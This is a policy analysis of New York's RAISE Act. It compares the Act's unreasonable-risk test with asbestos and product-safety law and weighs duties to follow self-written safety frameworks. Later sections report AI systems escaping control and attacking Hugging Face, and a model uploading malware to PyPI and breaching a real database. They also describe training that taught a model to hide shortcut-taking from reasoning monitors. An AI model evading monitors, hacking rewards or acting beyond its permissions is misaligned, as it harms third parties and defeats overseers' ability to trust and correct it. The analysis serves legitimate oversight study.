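| 0.1 points | $1 million: leave it out | $10 million: install it | $100,000: leave it out |
| 0.3 points | $3 million: install it | $30 million: install it | $300,000: leave it out |

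Either answer can change with the estimates used, and those of the two pandemic experts above differed by a factor of a hundred. This is the most serious form of the vagueness objection, because a developer could do the calculation honestly and still lose in court to someone with a different estimate.

But the error matters only when the cost and the benefit are fairly close. If the $2 million safeguard is estimated to prevent an expected $100 million of harm, it is well worth installing even if that estimate is ten times too high. The gap may be similarly wide in many disputes about AI safety, because a round of testing costs far less than the worst harms the Act covers.

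The deployment limit would have required a different comparison, because the precaution it demanded was withholding the model. If a six-month delay would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and release carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm, the expected cost of the harm is $10 million and release is reasonable under Hand's test. If the possible harm is instead a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost at the same 1% chance is $10 billion, and release is unreasonable.

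On this reading, the limit would have been quite permissive for the smallest harms it covered. US agencies commonly value a life at a little over $10 million when they assess regulations, so 100 deaths also come to about $1 billion. A developer could therefore defend a 1% chance of killing 100 people, though a judge might well refuse to reason about deaths this way. The bill did not specify whether a model's benefits counted.

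### Bicycles, mowers and cars

"Unreasonable risk" is an old phrase in American safety law. The Fifth Circuit cited some of the precedents in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the leading decision on asbestos. In one of them, a 1977 case on bicycle safety, another federal appeals court held that the word "unreasonable" "necessarily involves a balancing test like that familiar in tort law". The regulator had to weigh the severity and likelihood of injury against the harm the regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers. In another, a case about lawn mowers, the Fifth Circuit held that the regulator must prove that the risk is real and not speculative.

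These precedents partly support Bores. In consumer law, "unreasonable risk" mostly guides an agency, which then writes more exact rules. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires a walk-behind mower's blade to stop within three seconds of the user releasing the control. A manufacturer can test for that without deciding what "unreasonable" means. New York's bill did not provide for anyone to write such rules, so each developer would have had to apply the phrase directly.

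Some companies already have to judge whether a risk is unreasonable. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it learns that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Federal vehicle law goes further. It defines safety partly as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents", and it requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to notify owners and repair the cars, even if no regulation covers the part. A carmaker deciding whether to recall a car makes much the same judgment as a developer deciding whether to release a model, except that the carmaker usually has reports of failures from cars on the road.

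Vehicle law also suggests that developers could have a duty to reduce the risks of the most capable models even if nobody yet knows how to make those models safe. In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a court held that regulators could set standards which "require the development of new technology", so a duty to reduce a risk can exist before the means of reducing it do.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos is the best-known example of a government proving that something is dangerous and still losing in court. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk". The agency began work on asbestos in 1979. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives,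 or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

Manufacturers and others sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but objected mainly that the agency had compared a total ban only with taking no further action, when the Act required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The agency had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. The court said the agency should have considered the mildest option first, then stricter ones in turn.

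The costs also troubled the judges. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million a life. In a footnote, the court noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same period, more than twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The agency replied that the ban would also save lives after 2000, which it had not counted. The court would not let the agency justify costs, however high, by citing benefits it had chosen not to calculate, especially since a twenty-year-old worker would still be at risk decades after the calculation stopped.

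The agency had also refused to study what people would use instead of asbestos. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it hoped to prevent, and the court considered the agency's work on them the most impressive part of the rule. But a study the agency had commissioned raised doubts about whether the replacement brakes would be safe, and one of its authors warned that skidding cars might kill more people than the ban saved. The likely replacements for asbestos pipe involved known carcinogens. The court wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or a substitute causes it.

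The agency also made a procedural error by adopting a new way of estimating workers' exposure after its hearings had closed, which gave outsiders no chance to challenge it. For some products, the new method accounted for as much as 80% of the expected benefit.

The court did uphold the ban on products that companies had already stopped making. It also said the agency could ban future uses of asbestos, even though nobody can calculate the costs and benefits of a product that does not exist. The Act allowed this because it covered anything that "will present" an unreasonable risk.

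### What Congress changed in 2016

The agency largely gave up on restricting existing chemicals after this defeat. It did not finish another rule restricting one under the same section until 2019 (McLean, 2020, *Three Years After*). Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a "dead letter".

Congress rewrote it in the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). The agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it is, the agency must regulate the chemical until the unreasonable risk is gone. As McLean explains, costs still matter when the agency chooses how to regulate the chemical, and it can grant temporary exemptions, for example for a critical use that has no safer alternative. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, as Squire Patton Boggs (2016) noted.

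This changed the meaning of the phrase considerably. Someone could defend a risk under the old law by showing that removing it cost too much. The new law requires the agency to judge the risk without considering that cost, so the agency can't use Hand's comparison and has to decide how much risk is too much.

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, a common type of asbestos, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown that they were entitled to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under the Act to survive an appeal. The decision is a weak precedent because the court never considered whether the ban was justified.

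Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had cancelled the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and its finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found the risk assessment arbitrary and not supported by substantial evidence. Congress had removed costs from the definition of unreasonable risk, but the agency still had to prove the risk, and it failed to do so even for a chemical it could study directly.

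### What carries over to AI models

A New York judge would probably have asked some of the questions that the Fifth Circuit asked in 1991. The deployment limit had no "least burdensome" clause, but an attorney general who wanted to block a release would still have had to explain why a better filter or a restricted launch was not enough. The court's question about substitutes also applies, because keeping a new model off the market may prevent little harm if a rival already offers a model that gives the same help with a pathogen, or has published the weights of one.

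Much of the 1991 decision would not have applied to New York's ban. The Fifth Circuit was reviewing a rule for an entire industry under a federal statute that told the agency to consider costs. New York's attorney general would have had to prove a case about one company's model under a state law that did not mention costs. New York's courts could also have read "unreasonable" differently, since a federal court's reading of a federal law does not bind them when they interpret state law.

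The evidence would have differed even more, because the EPA had deaths to count and decades of medical research, while an attorney general would have had test results and expert opinion. If a judge had read "real" risk to mean one that had already hurt people, the limit could never have stopped a new kind of catastrophe. The bill's wording weighed against that reading, because it covered a release that "would create" an unreasonable risk, much as the chemicals law covered products that "will present" one.

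Time would also have been short. The asbestos rule took ten years to write and failed two years later, whereas developers replace their models within months. A case against a release would therefore have been useful only if a judge granted a temporary order early, before either side had assembled its full evidence.

### What the limit would have added to negligence law

The 2026 text leaves negligence law in place, so anyone injured by a model can still argue that the developer was careless. That person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused their injury by doing so. If someone used a model in a biological attack, the developer would answer that the attacker caused the harm. The New York State Senate's 2025 text expressly let developers make a similar argument, that another person or factor was responsible.

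Negligence law covers some harms that the deployment limit did not, such as an accident that hurts one person or a cyberattack that a human directs at every step. But the limit would have let the state sue before anyone was hurt and ask a judge to stop the release, while an ordinary negligence suit starts with an injury and usually ends in a payment.

For most products, making companies pay damages after an accident works tolerably well, because it gives them a reason to prevent accidents. This fails when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million, because it cannot lose more than $20 billion. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth its price to society, but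 not to the developer. The prospect of paying damages would not persuade the developer to install it, but an injunction could make it do so.

States can sometimes ask a court to stop a public nuisance before it injures anyone. New York's attorney general might try this against a dangerous model, but it would be a novel use of the doctrine. The judge would face the same uncertainty about the risk and would have no statute on AI models to apply.

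### What current tests can show a judge

Estimating the chance of a biological attack requires knowing how many people will try, how often they will get past the model's safeguards, how much its answers will help them, and how likely they are to succeed at the remaining laboratory work. Developers' tests provide the most information about the safeguards, some about how much the answers help, and almost none about how many people will try.

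Even the part of the risk that testers can measure is hard to estimate precisely when failures are rare. In the earlier example, testers got past the pathogen model's filter in 8 of 100 attempts. Even if the filter had blocked all 100, the result could not have ruled out a 3% failure rate with much confidence, because a filter that lets through 3% of attempts would still block 100 independent attempts about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them blocked. Real attackers may also think of tricks that the testers did not.

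The events of 2026 make some of the danger harder to call speculative. An attorney general could have cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of a real risk of automated crime, but a judge could not have inferred from it how likely such a system was to cause $1 billion in damage.

The companies probably have better evidence. Internal test results like those Axios reported in November would have been about the best evidence available in a case under the deployment limit. But without a right to see test records on request, the attorney general would have had to suspect a problem before obtaining them.

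A judge could still have decided the clearer cases. Whatever the exact probability of harm, a developer would have had a poor defence if it ran no tests for biological misuse, or if it published a model's weights after its own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The case against the developer whose filter failed 8 times in 100 is harder. The attorney general might well have lost it by arguing about the total risk, and it would have been easier to argue about the filter. If the developer could have cheaply halved the failures before release, a judge would not have needed a precise probability to find the release unreasonable.

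## Whether a duty to follow one's own framework limits conduct

Under the 2026 text, a judge would decide whether a developer had followed its own framework, and would not have to decide whether a risk was reasonable. In the New York State Senate's amending bill, section 1421 requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework, and section 1427 lets the attorney general seek a fine from one that does not.

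The duty to follow one's own framework limits conduct. If a company promised in its framework to allow two weeks of outside testing but allowed only three days, it would break the law even if it admitted this in its transparency report and published every other document the Act requires.

A duty to follow its own framework is unusual in that the developer writes the rule that binds it. Contracts also hold people to words they chose, but the other party can refuse to sign until the terms improve, while a developer's framework needs no one else's signature. A website's privacy policy is a closer comparison. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking their own privacy policies, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to draft policies that permit a great deal.

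### Two companies and one model

Two hypothetical large developers have new models that are equally capable. In tests, each model breaks into 9 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. Company A wrote in its framework that it would not deploy a model that broke into more than 5. Company B wrote that a committee of senior staff would weigh the test results against the model's benefits. Both companies release their models.

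Company A has broken the law, but Company B has not, provided its committee met and did the weighing, even though its model is just as dangerous. Under the 2025 text, a court would have judged both releases by the same standard, whatever the companies had written beforehand.

Company B's framework still limits it a little. If executives released the model before the committee had seen the results, Company B would be in breach too. The attorney general could also object if the framework described the weighing in a single sentence, since the Act requires detail. But Company B could fix that by describing at length who sits on the committee, what they read and how they vote, and it would remain just as free to release the model.

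A company can write a promise that sounds like a limit but leaves the decision to the company. For example, if it promises that "We will not deploy a model above this threshold unless we judge the risk to be adequately mitigated," the company still decides what is adequate.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose Company A thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model will exceed the limit, and that waiting for better safeguards would then cost it $100 million in lost sales. If it means to keep its word, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million (0.2 × $100 million). Company B has no such cost. Company A also has two ways to avoid waiting:

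| If the model exceeds the limit, Company A can | Cost under the Act | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the safeguards improve | None | $100 million in lost sales |
| Release the model and break its promise | Up to $1 million for a first violation, and possibly a court order | Lost trust |
| Amend the framework, then release the model | None, if it publishes the change and a justification | Some embarrassment |

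A $1 million fine will not stop a company that would lose $100 million by waiting. But it also gives the company little reason to weaken its promises, since they add at most $200,000 in expected fines (0.2 × $1 million). A much larger fine would make Company A more likely to keep its promise, but also more likely to replace that promise with Company B's wording. The deployment limit avoided this problem because a developer could not lower the standard by editing a document.

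According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature's late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes also exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, an exemption that New York copied.

Competition strengthens the incentive, because a company that is alone in promising to hold back a model may lose customers to its rivals. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had left its testing environment, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by monitoring models during training and evaluation (Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI could have bound itself by writing such monitoring into its own framework, but only a law would also bind its competitors.

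### Pressure to promise more

Some business partners might prefer Company A. A bank could ask to see the framework before buying access to a model, and an insurer could charge Company B more for liability cover. Investors might worry that one disaster would destroy the company. But shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements, which gives its lawyers another reason to avoid firm promises.

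These pressures are plausible, but their strength is hard to judge. They also come from parties with their own interests to protect. A bank, for example, has good reason to care whether a model leaks its customers' data, but much less reason to care whether it helps a stranger make a virus.

The required level of detail may limit conduct more, because a company that must explain what it does at each threshold will find it harder to commit to nothing. But even in California, officials still have to decide how detailed a framework must be, and Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers count this among the early choices that will shape the law for years. The phrase "in detail" in New York's law leaves a similar question open.

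A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. This should discourage Company A from dropping its limit just because a model has exceeded it, since reporters and safety groups would notice. But the thirty days start when the company makes the change, so Company A could remove the limit on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31. Until then, the published framework would still contain the limit.

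The attorney general could respond that the Act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old limit arguably binds the company until the new text appears. Leaving an abandoned promise on a website might also count as a misleading statement. A developer would reply that the legislature allowed thirty days to publish the new text, so it must have expected a delay.

The Act also sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently satisfy the requirement by writing that a competitor had already released a similar model. The Act does not require the company to keep the old version of its framework online either, so outsiders can compare the two versions only if someone saved a copy.

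### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same duty has applied in California since January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

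OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report it published with the model, and it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

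The Midas Project doubted the finding because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that the dispute led to a penalty. The dispute still shows how a case like Company A's might go. Company A would probably say that it had kept its promise and that its critics had misread the promise.

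A New York judge would then have to interpret a sentence that the company drafted. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party who wrote it, but when the state wants to punish someone, they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. The attorney general might do better by arguing that an unclear framework does not describe "in detail" how the developer applies its mitigations. The state could win a fine that way, but it would not establish that the company should have held the model back.

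OpenAI's clarification also shows a weakness in the thirty-day rule. A developer that adds a condition to one of its safeguards has probably made a material change and must justify it. But the developer will nearly always say that it was only explaining what the words always meant, which would not count as a change.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 asked companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly", which he thought made OpenAI's alleged breach especially embarrassing. But the case also helps defenders of such laws, because within days the group could read OpenAI's framework, compare it with the release and accuse the company of breaking the law. Without the duty to comply, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary commitment.

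### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, during 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to what the company may redact, how it reviews its reports and which dates they cover.

Changes to thresholds deserve close attention because a developer's other promises often apply only once a model reaches one. A company that moves a threshold from "helps a trained biologist" to "guides a novice" can postpone every safeguard in its framework without changing any of them. A revision can also be stricter for some models and laxer for others. The Act requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification, but readers have to work out for themselves whether the company now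 promises more or less.

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives those it has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for getting past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who get past the filters. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It reported reaching the goal on October 6, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September.

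This promise is quite specific, since it names a test and a deadline, although Anthropic judged the result itself. It is also carefully drafted, because a company that announces only moderate confidence in reaching a goal has hardly promised to reach it. If missing a research goal counted as failing to comply with a framework, companies would have a strong reason to set easier goals or stop publishing them. Treating such goals as separate from the framework may therefore be sensible, but it means that some of a developer's most ambitious statements may not bind it.

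On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The deployment limit could have required such a pause. Because the pause was announced in an essay and not in Anthropic's framework, the company can presumably end it when it likes. If Anthropic wrote the pause into its framework, with conditions for ending it, then a release that did not meet those conditions would break the law in both states.

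### Whether outsiders can check what a developer discloses

Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of whether a duty to follow one's own framework limits conduct, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of them several times in 2026. In May, it reviewed the February report's section on automated research and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version (METR, 2026).

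In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the part of the August report about models acting against their developer's wishes. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

For METR's next project, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed its employees about fifteen times, and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

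METR's staff also read a private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

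A framework can attach new duties to a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic would probably have had a good defence if it had made the same statement under New York's law. Its best estimate was below two, so the attorney general would have struggled to show that the statement was unreasonable or in bad faith. But anyone who read only the public version missed the company's doubt about it. A developer can comply with the ban on misleading statements and still omit the sentence that would have worried people most.

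The measurement was also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Given that range, a company that promises to act at a factor of two can often honestly argue that it has not reached that threshold. OpenAI gained the same advantage by relying on substitute tests for autonomy. Critics of the deployment limit complained that nobody could measure an unreasonable risk. The same complaint applies to a precise threshold in a developer's framework if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it.

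According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, and New York's law also lets developers redact trade secrets. But the redactions mean readers must trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and METR had access only because Anthropic agreed.

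The findings still had an effect. Two weeks later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic had raised fears of an imminent catastrophe. They also reported that an updated version of the federal FRONTIER Act treated self-improvement by AI systems as a new category of catastrophic risk. Disclosure can inform lawmakers, as its defenders expect, at least when a capable outsider first gains access to the company.

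In its August report, Anthropic volunteered that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it revised its February verdict for the worse (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing so much that it "did not have to disclose", provided that the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. If a company's framework required such filters for every user, a lapse like this would probably be a breach in New York, and the company's report would give the attorney general the evidence for a case.

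### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Bonta alleges in his complaint that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

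OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so Bonta might be able to base a claim under it on a breach of SB 53. But the general laws let him seek more remedies. He wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

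Xinhua reports that Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Even if this is true, OpenAI did not necessarily break SB 53 by keeping quiet about the rest, because that law, like New York's, mostly requires reports of incidents in which somebody was hurt.

The fuller count came from an investigation in which Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas too, but will first need some reason to suspect a problem, such as the break-in at another company that prompted California's subpoena.

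New York has not yet enforced the RAISE Act. Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so California's first year is good evidence of what they will promise New York. It is weaker evidence of how New York will respond if they break a promise, because the two states have different officials and California has not yet tested the duty to comply in court.

### Court orders without an injunction clause

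The loss of the 2025 text's injunction clause matters less than it would if fines were the only remedy left, because section 1424 of the new article preserves remedies under other laws. The most useful of these is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law.

Section 63(12) lets the attorney general ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop a business from engaging in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, and "persistent" includes continuing an illegal act. A company that released one model in breach of its framework, and kept it on sale to millions of users, could easily meet either definition. If the company objected that the legislature deliberately removed the injunction clause from the Act, section 1424 would be a fairly strong answer.

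If the attorney general obtained such an order against each of the two companies, Company A would have to follow its framework, which would mean withdrawing the model. Company B, if it had skipped its committee meeting, would have to hold one, but the committee could then approve the same release. The missing injunction clause therefore matters much less than the missing deployment limit.

The attorney general could also sue for deception without relying on the Act. Section 63(12) defines fraud to include concealment and false promises, and New York courts have not required proof that the business intended to deceive. The Act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to its own ban. A developer with a defence under the Act might therefore still lose under Section 63(12), especially if it had advertised a safeguard it did not use.

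Section 349 of the General Business Law is another possibility. It long covered deceptive business practices, and a 2025 amendment, the FAIR Business Practices Act, extended it to unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test resembles the balancing courts would probably have done under the deployment limit, and it does not depend on what a developer wrote in its framework. But the legislature did not write section 349 with AI models in mind, and a developer would argue that lawmakers considered and then repealed a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

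## Whether either text requires alignment training or any other method

Neither text of the RAISE Act requires a developer to use particular methods to make a model safe. Whichever law the attorney general used, a judge would look at what the model did or what its developer had promised.

One such method is alignment training, which aims to make the model itself behave safely, so that even with its filters switched off it would not give a dangerous answer or break into a computer to finish a task.

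Both texts mention training, but not as a safety measure. The 2026 text mentions reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, only in its rule for how to count computing power.

### How the 2025 text could have reached a training method

The safeguards duty could have required a method without naming it, if the method was cheap and known to work. Anthropic described a possible example on its alignment research blog. One of its evaluations puts a model in an ethical dilemma while it works alone with software tools. After Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma, the rate of misbehaviour in the evaluation fell to zero. Anthropic found this surprising because the chats did not involve a model acting on its own.

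Suppose a developer could have applied this method for $100,000 but did not, and released a model that broke into computers unprompted in 10 of 100 tests. The attorney general could have argued that the developer's safeguards were not "appropriate", and the low cost would have counted against the developer when a court considered whether the risk was reasonable. But if the developer had restricted the model's permissions so that the break-ins failed, its safeguards might have been appropriate without the extra training. The lack of training would have mattered only if the other measures left too much risk.

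The developer could also have argued that the method was unproven, because a model that behaves perfectly in one evaluation may misbehave in another situation.

The New York State Senate's 2025 text was better suited to crimes that a model commits by itself than to bioweapons, because its "probable consequence" test did not apply to such crimes. For harm that a human inflicted, it mattered under the text whether "alternative design" could have prevented the harm, and a court might well have counted a different way of training the model as an alternative design.

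The yearly review could also have made training relevant, because developers had to take account of "industry best practices" and change their protocols "if necessary". A developer could have considered a method that all its rivals used and decided that it did not need it, but after the review it could hardly have claimed in court that it did not know about the method.

### What the 2026 text asks about methods

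The 2026 text requires a framework to cover, among other things, "industry consensus best practices". The word "consensus" probably makes this requirement weaker than the 2025 wording, because a developer can point to one respected company that does things differently.

There may be little consensus on training methods for a law to incorporate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares what developers have promised, lists elements such as conditions for halting deployment, the timing of evaluations and accountability arrangements. A company can adopt these without changing how it trains a model.

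Because the Act leaves the choice of mitigations to the developer, a framework that relied entirely on filters, with no alignment training, could comply.

### The clauses on oversight and deception

Two clauses in the 2026 text come close to addressing alignment. The first requires the framework to cover the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, for example by switching off the logs that staff rely on. The developer could train the model not to do this, use another model to monitor it, or deny it access to the logs. The Act requires the developer only to describe whichever approach it takes.

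The second requires a developer to report to DIGIT, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring (New York State Senate, 2026).

The report must give the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The report does not have to explain what in the model's training might have caused the deception, or what the developer will do about it. The developer may keep using the model unless its framework requires it to stop. The public will not see the report, though DIGIT must include anonymized, combined information about incidents in its yearly reports from 2028.

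A case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 shows how much the deception clause leaves out. During a cybersecurity test, a configuration error gave its model Claude Mythos 5 internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

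Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it had tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the deception clause would not apply. Nobody was hurt either, so the developer would probably have had nothing to report under the Act.

A regulator might dispute that reading and call the model's behavior deception. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the record of the attack, one kind missed it because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic also found weak evidence, from examining the model's internal workings, that the model's statements might not have matched its internal state. The developer would reply that a model that misleads a monitor through bad reasoning is not using a "technique", and it would probably win.

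A developer also has to find an incident before it can report it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed an attack from January 2026. Anthropic found that attack in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The Act requires a developer to describe how it identifies incidents but sets no minimum for how much it must search, so a developer that searches less will have less to report.

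### What developers publish about training

Developers treat training as a mitigation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "Model Training" first in its chapter on mitigations, ahead of safeguards on the model's answers, monitoring after launch and restricted access.

Their commitments mostly concern results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy highly capable models until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves it free to choose the means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. OpenAI has since become more specific about checking for misalignment. For its Astra model, it introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment", though it can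 use any training method to get a model through the gate.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims for models that "consistently behave in line with our Constitution", the document describing how Claude should behave. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noticed in the autumn that the roadmap contained no specific alignment goal.

Where a company writes its promises may affect whether they bind it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May, a few months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework. A promise about training made only in the voluntary document may not be part of the framework the company must follow. The attorney general could answer that the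 Act defines a framework by its contents, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would support that argument, because it says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Some facts about training matter for safety even though they don't describe a safety measure. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble. OpenAI says it now monitors all of Astra's written reasoning. This monitoring works only if the model writes down what it is actually doing.

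In October 2026 Google published evidence of how training can undermine this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes.

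Cheng quotes the figures from Google's longer report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

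Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. Dragan and Popa cited the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

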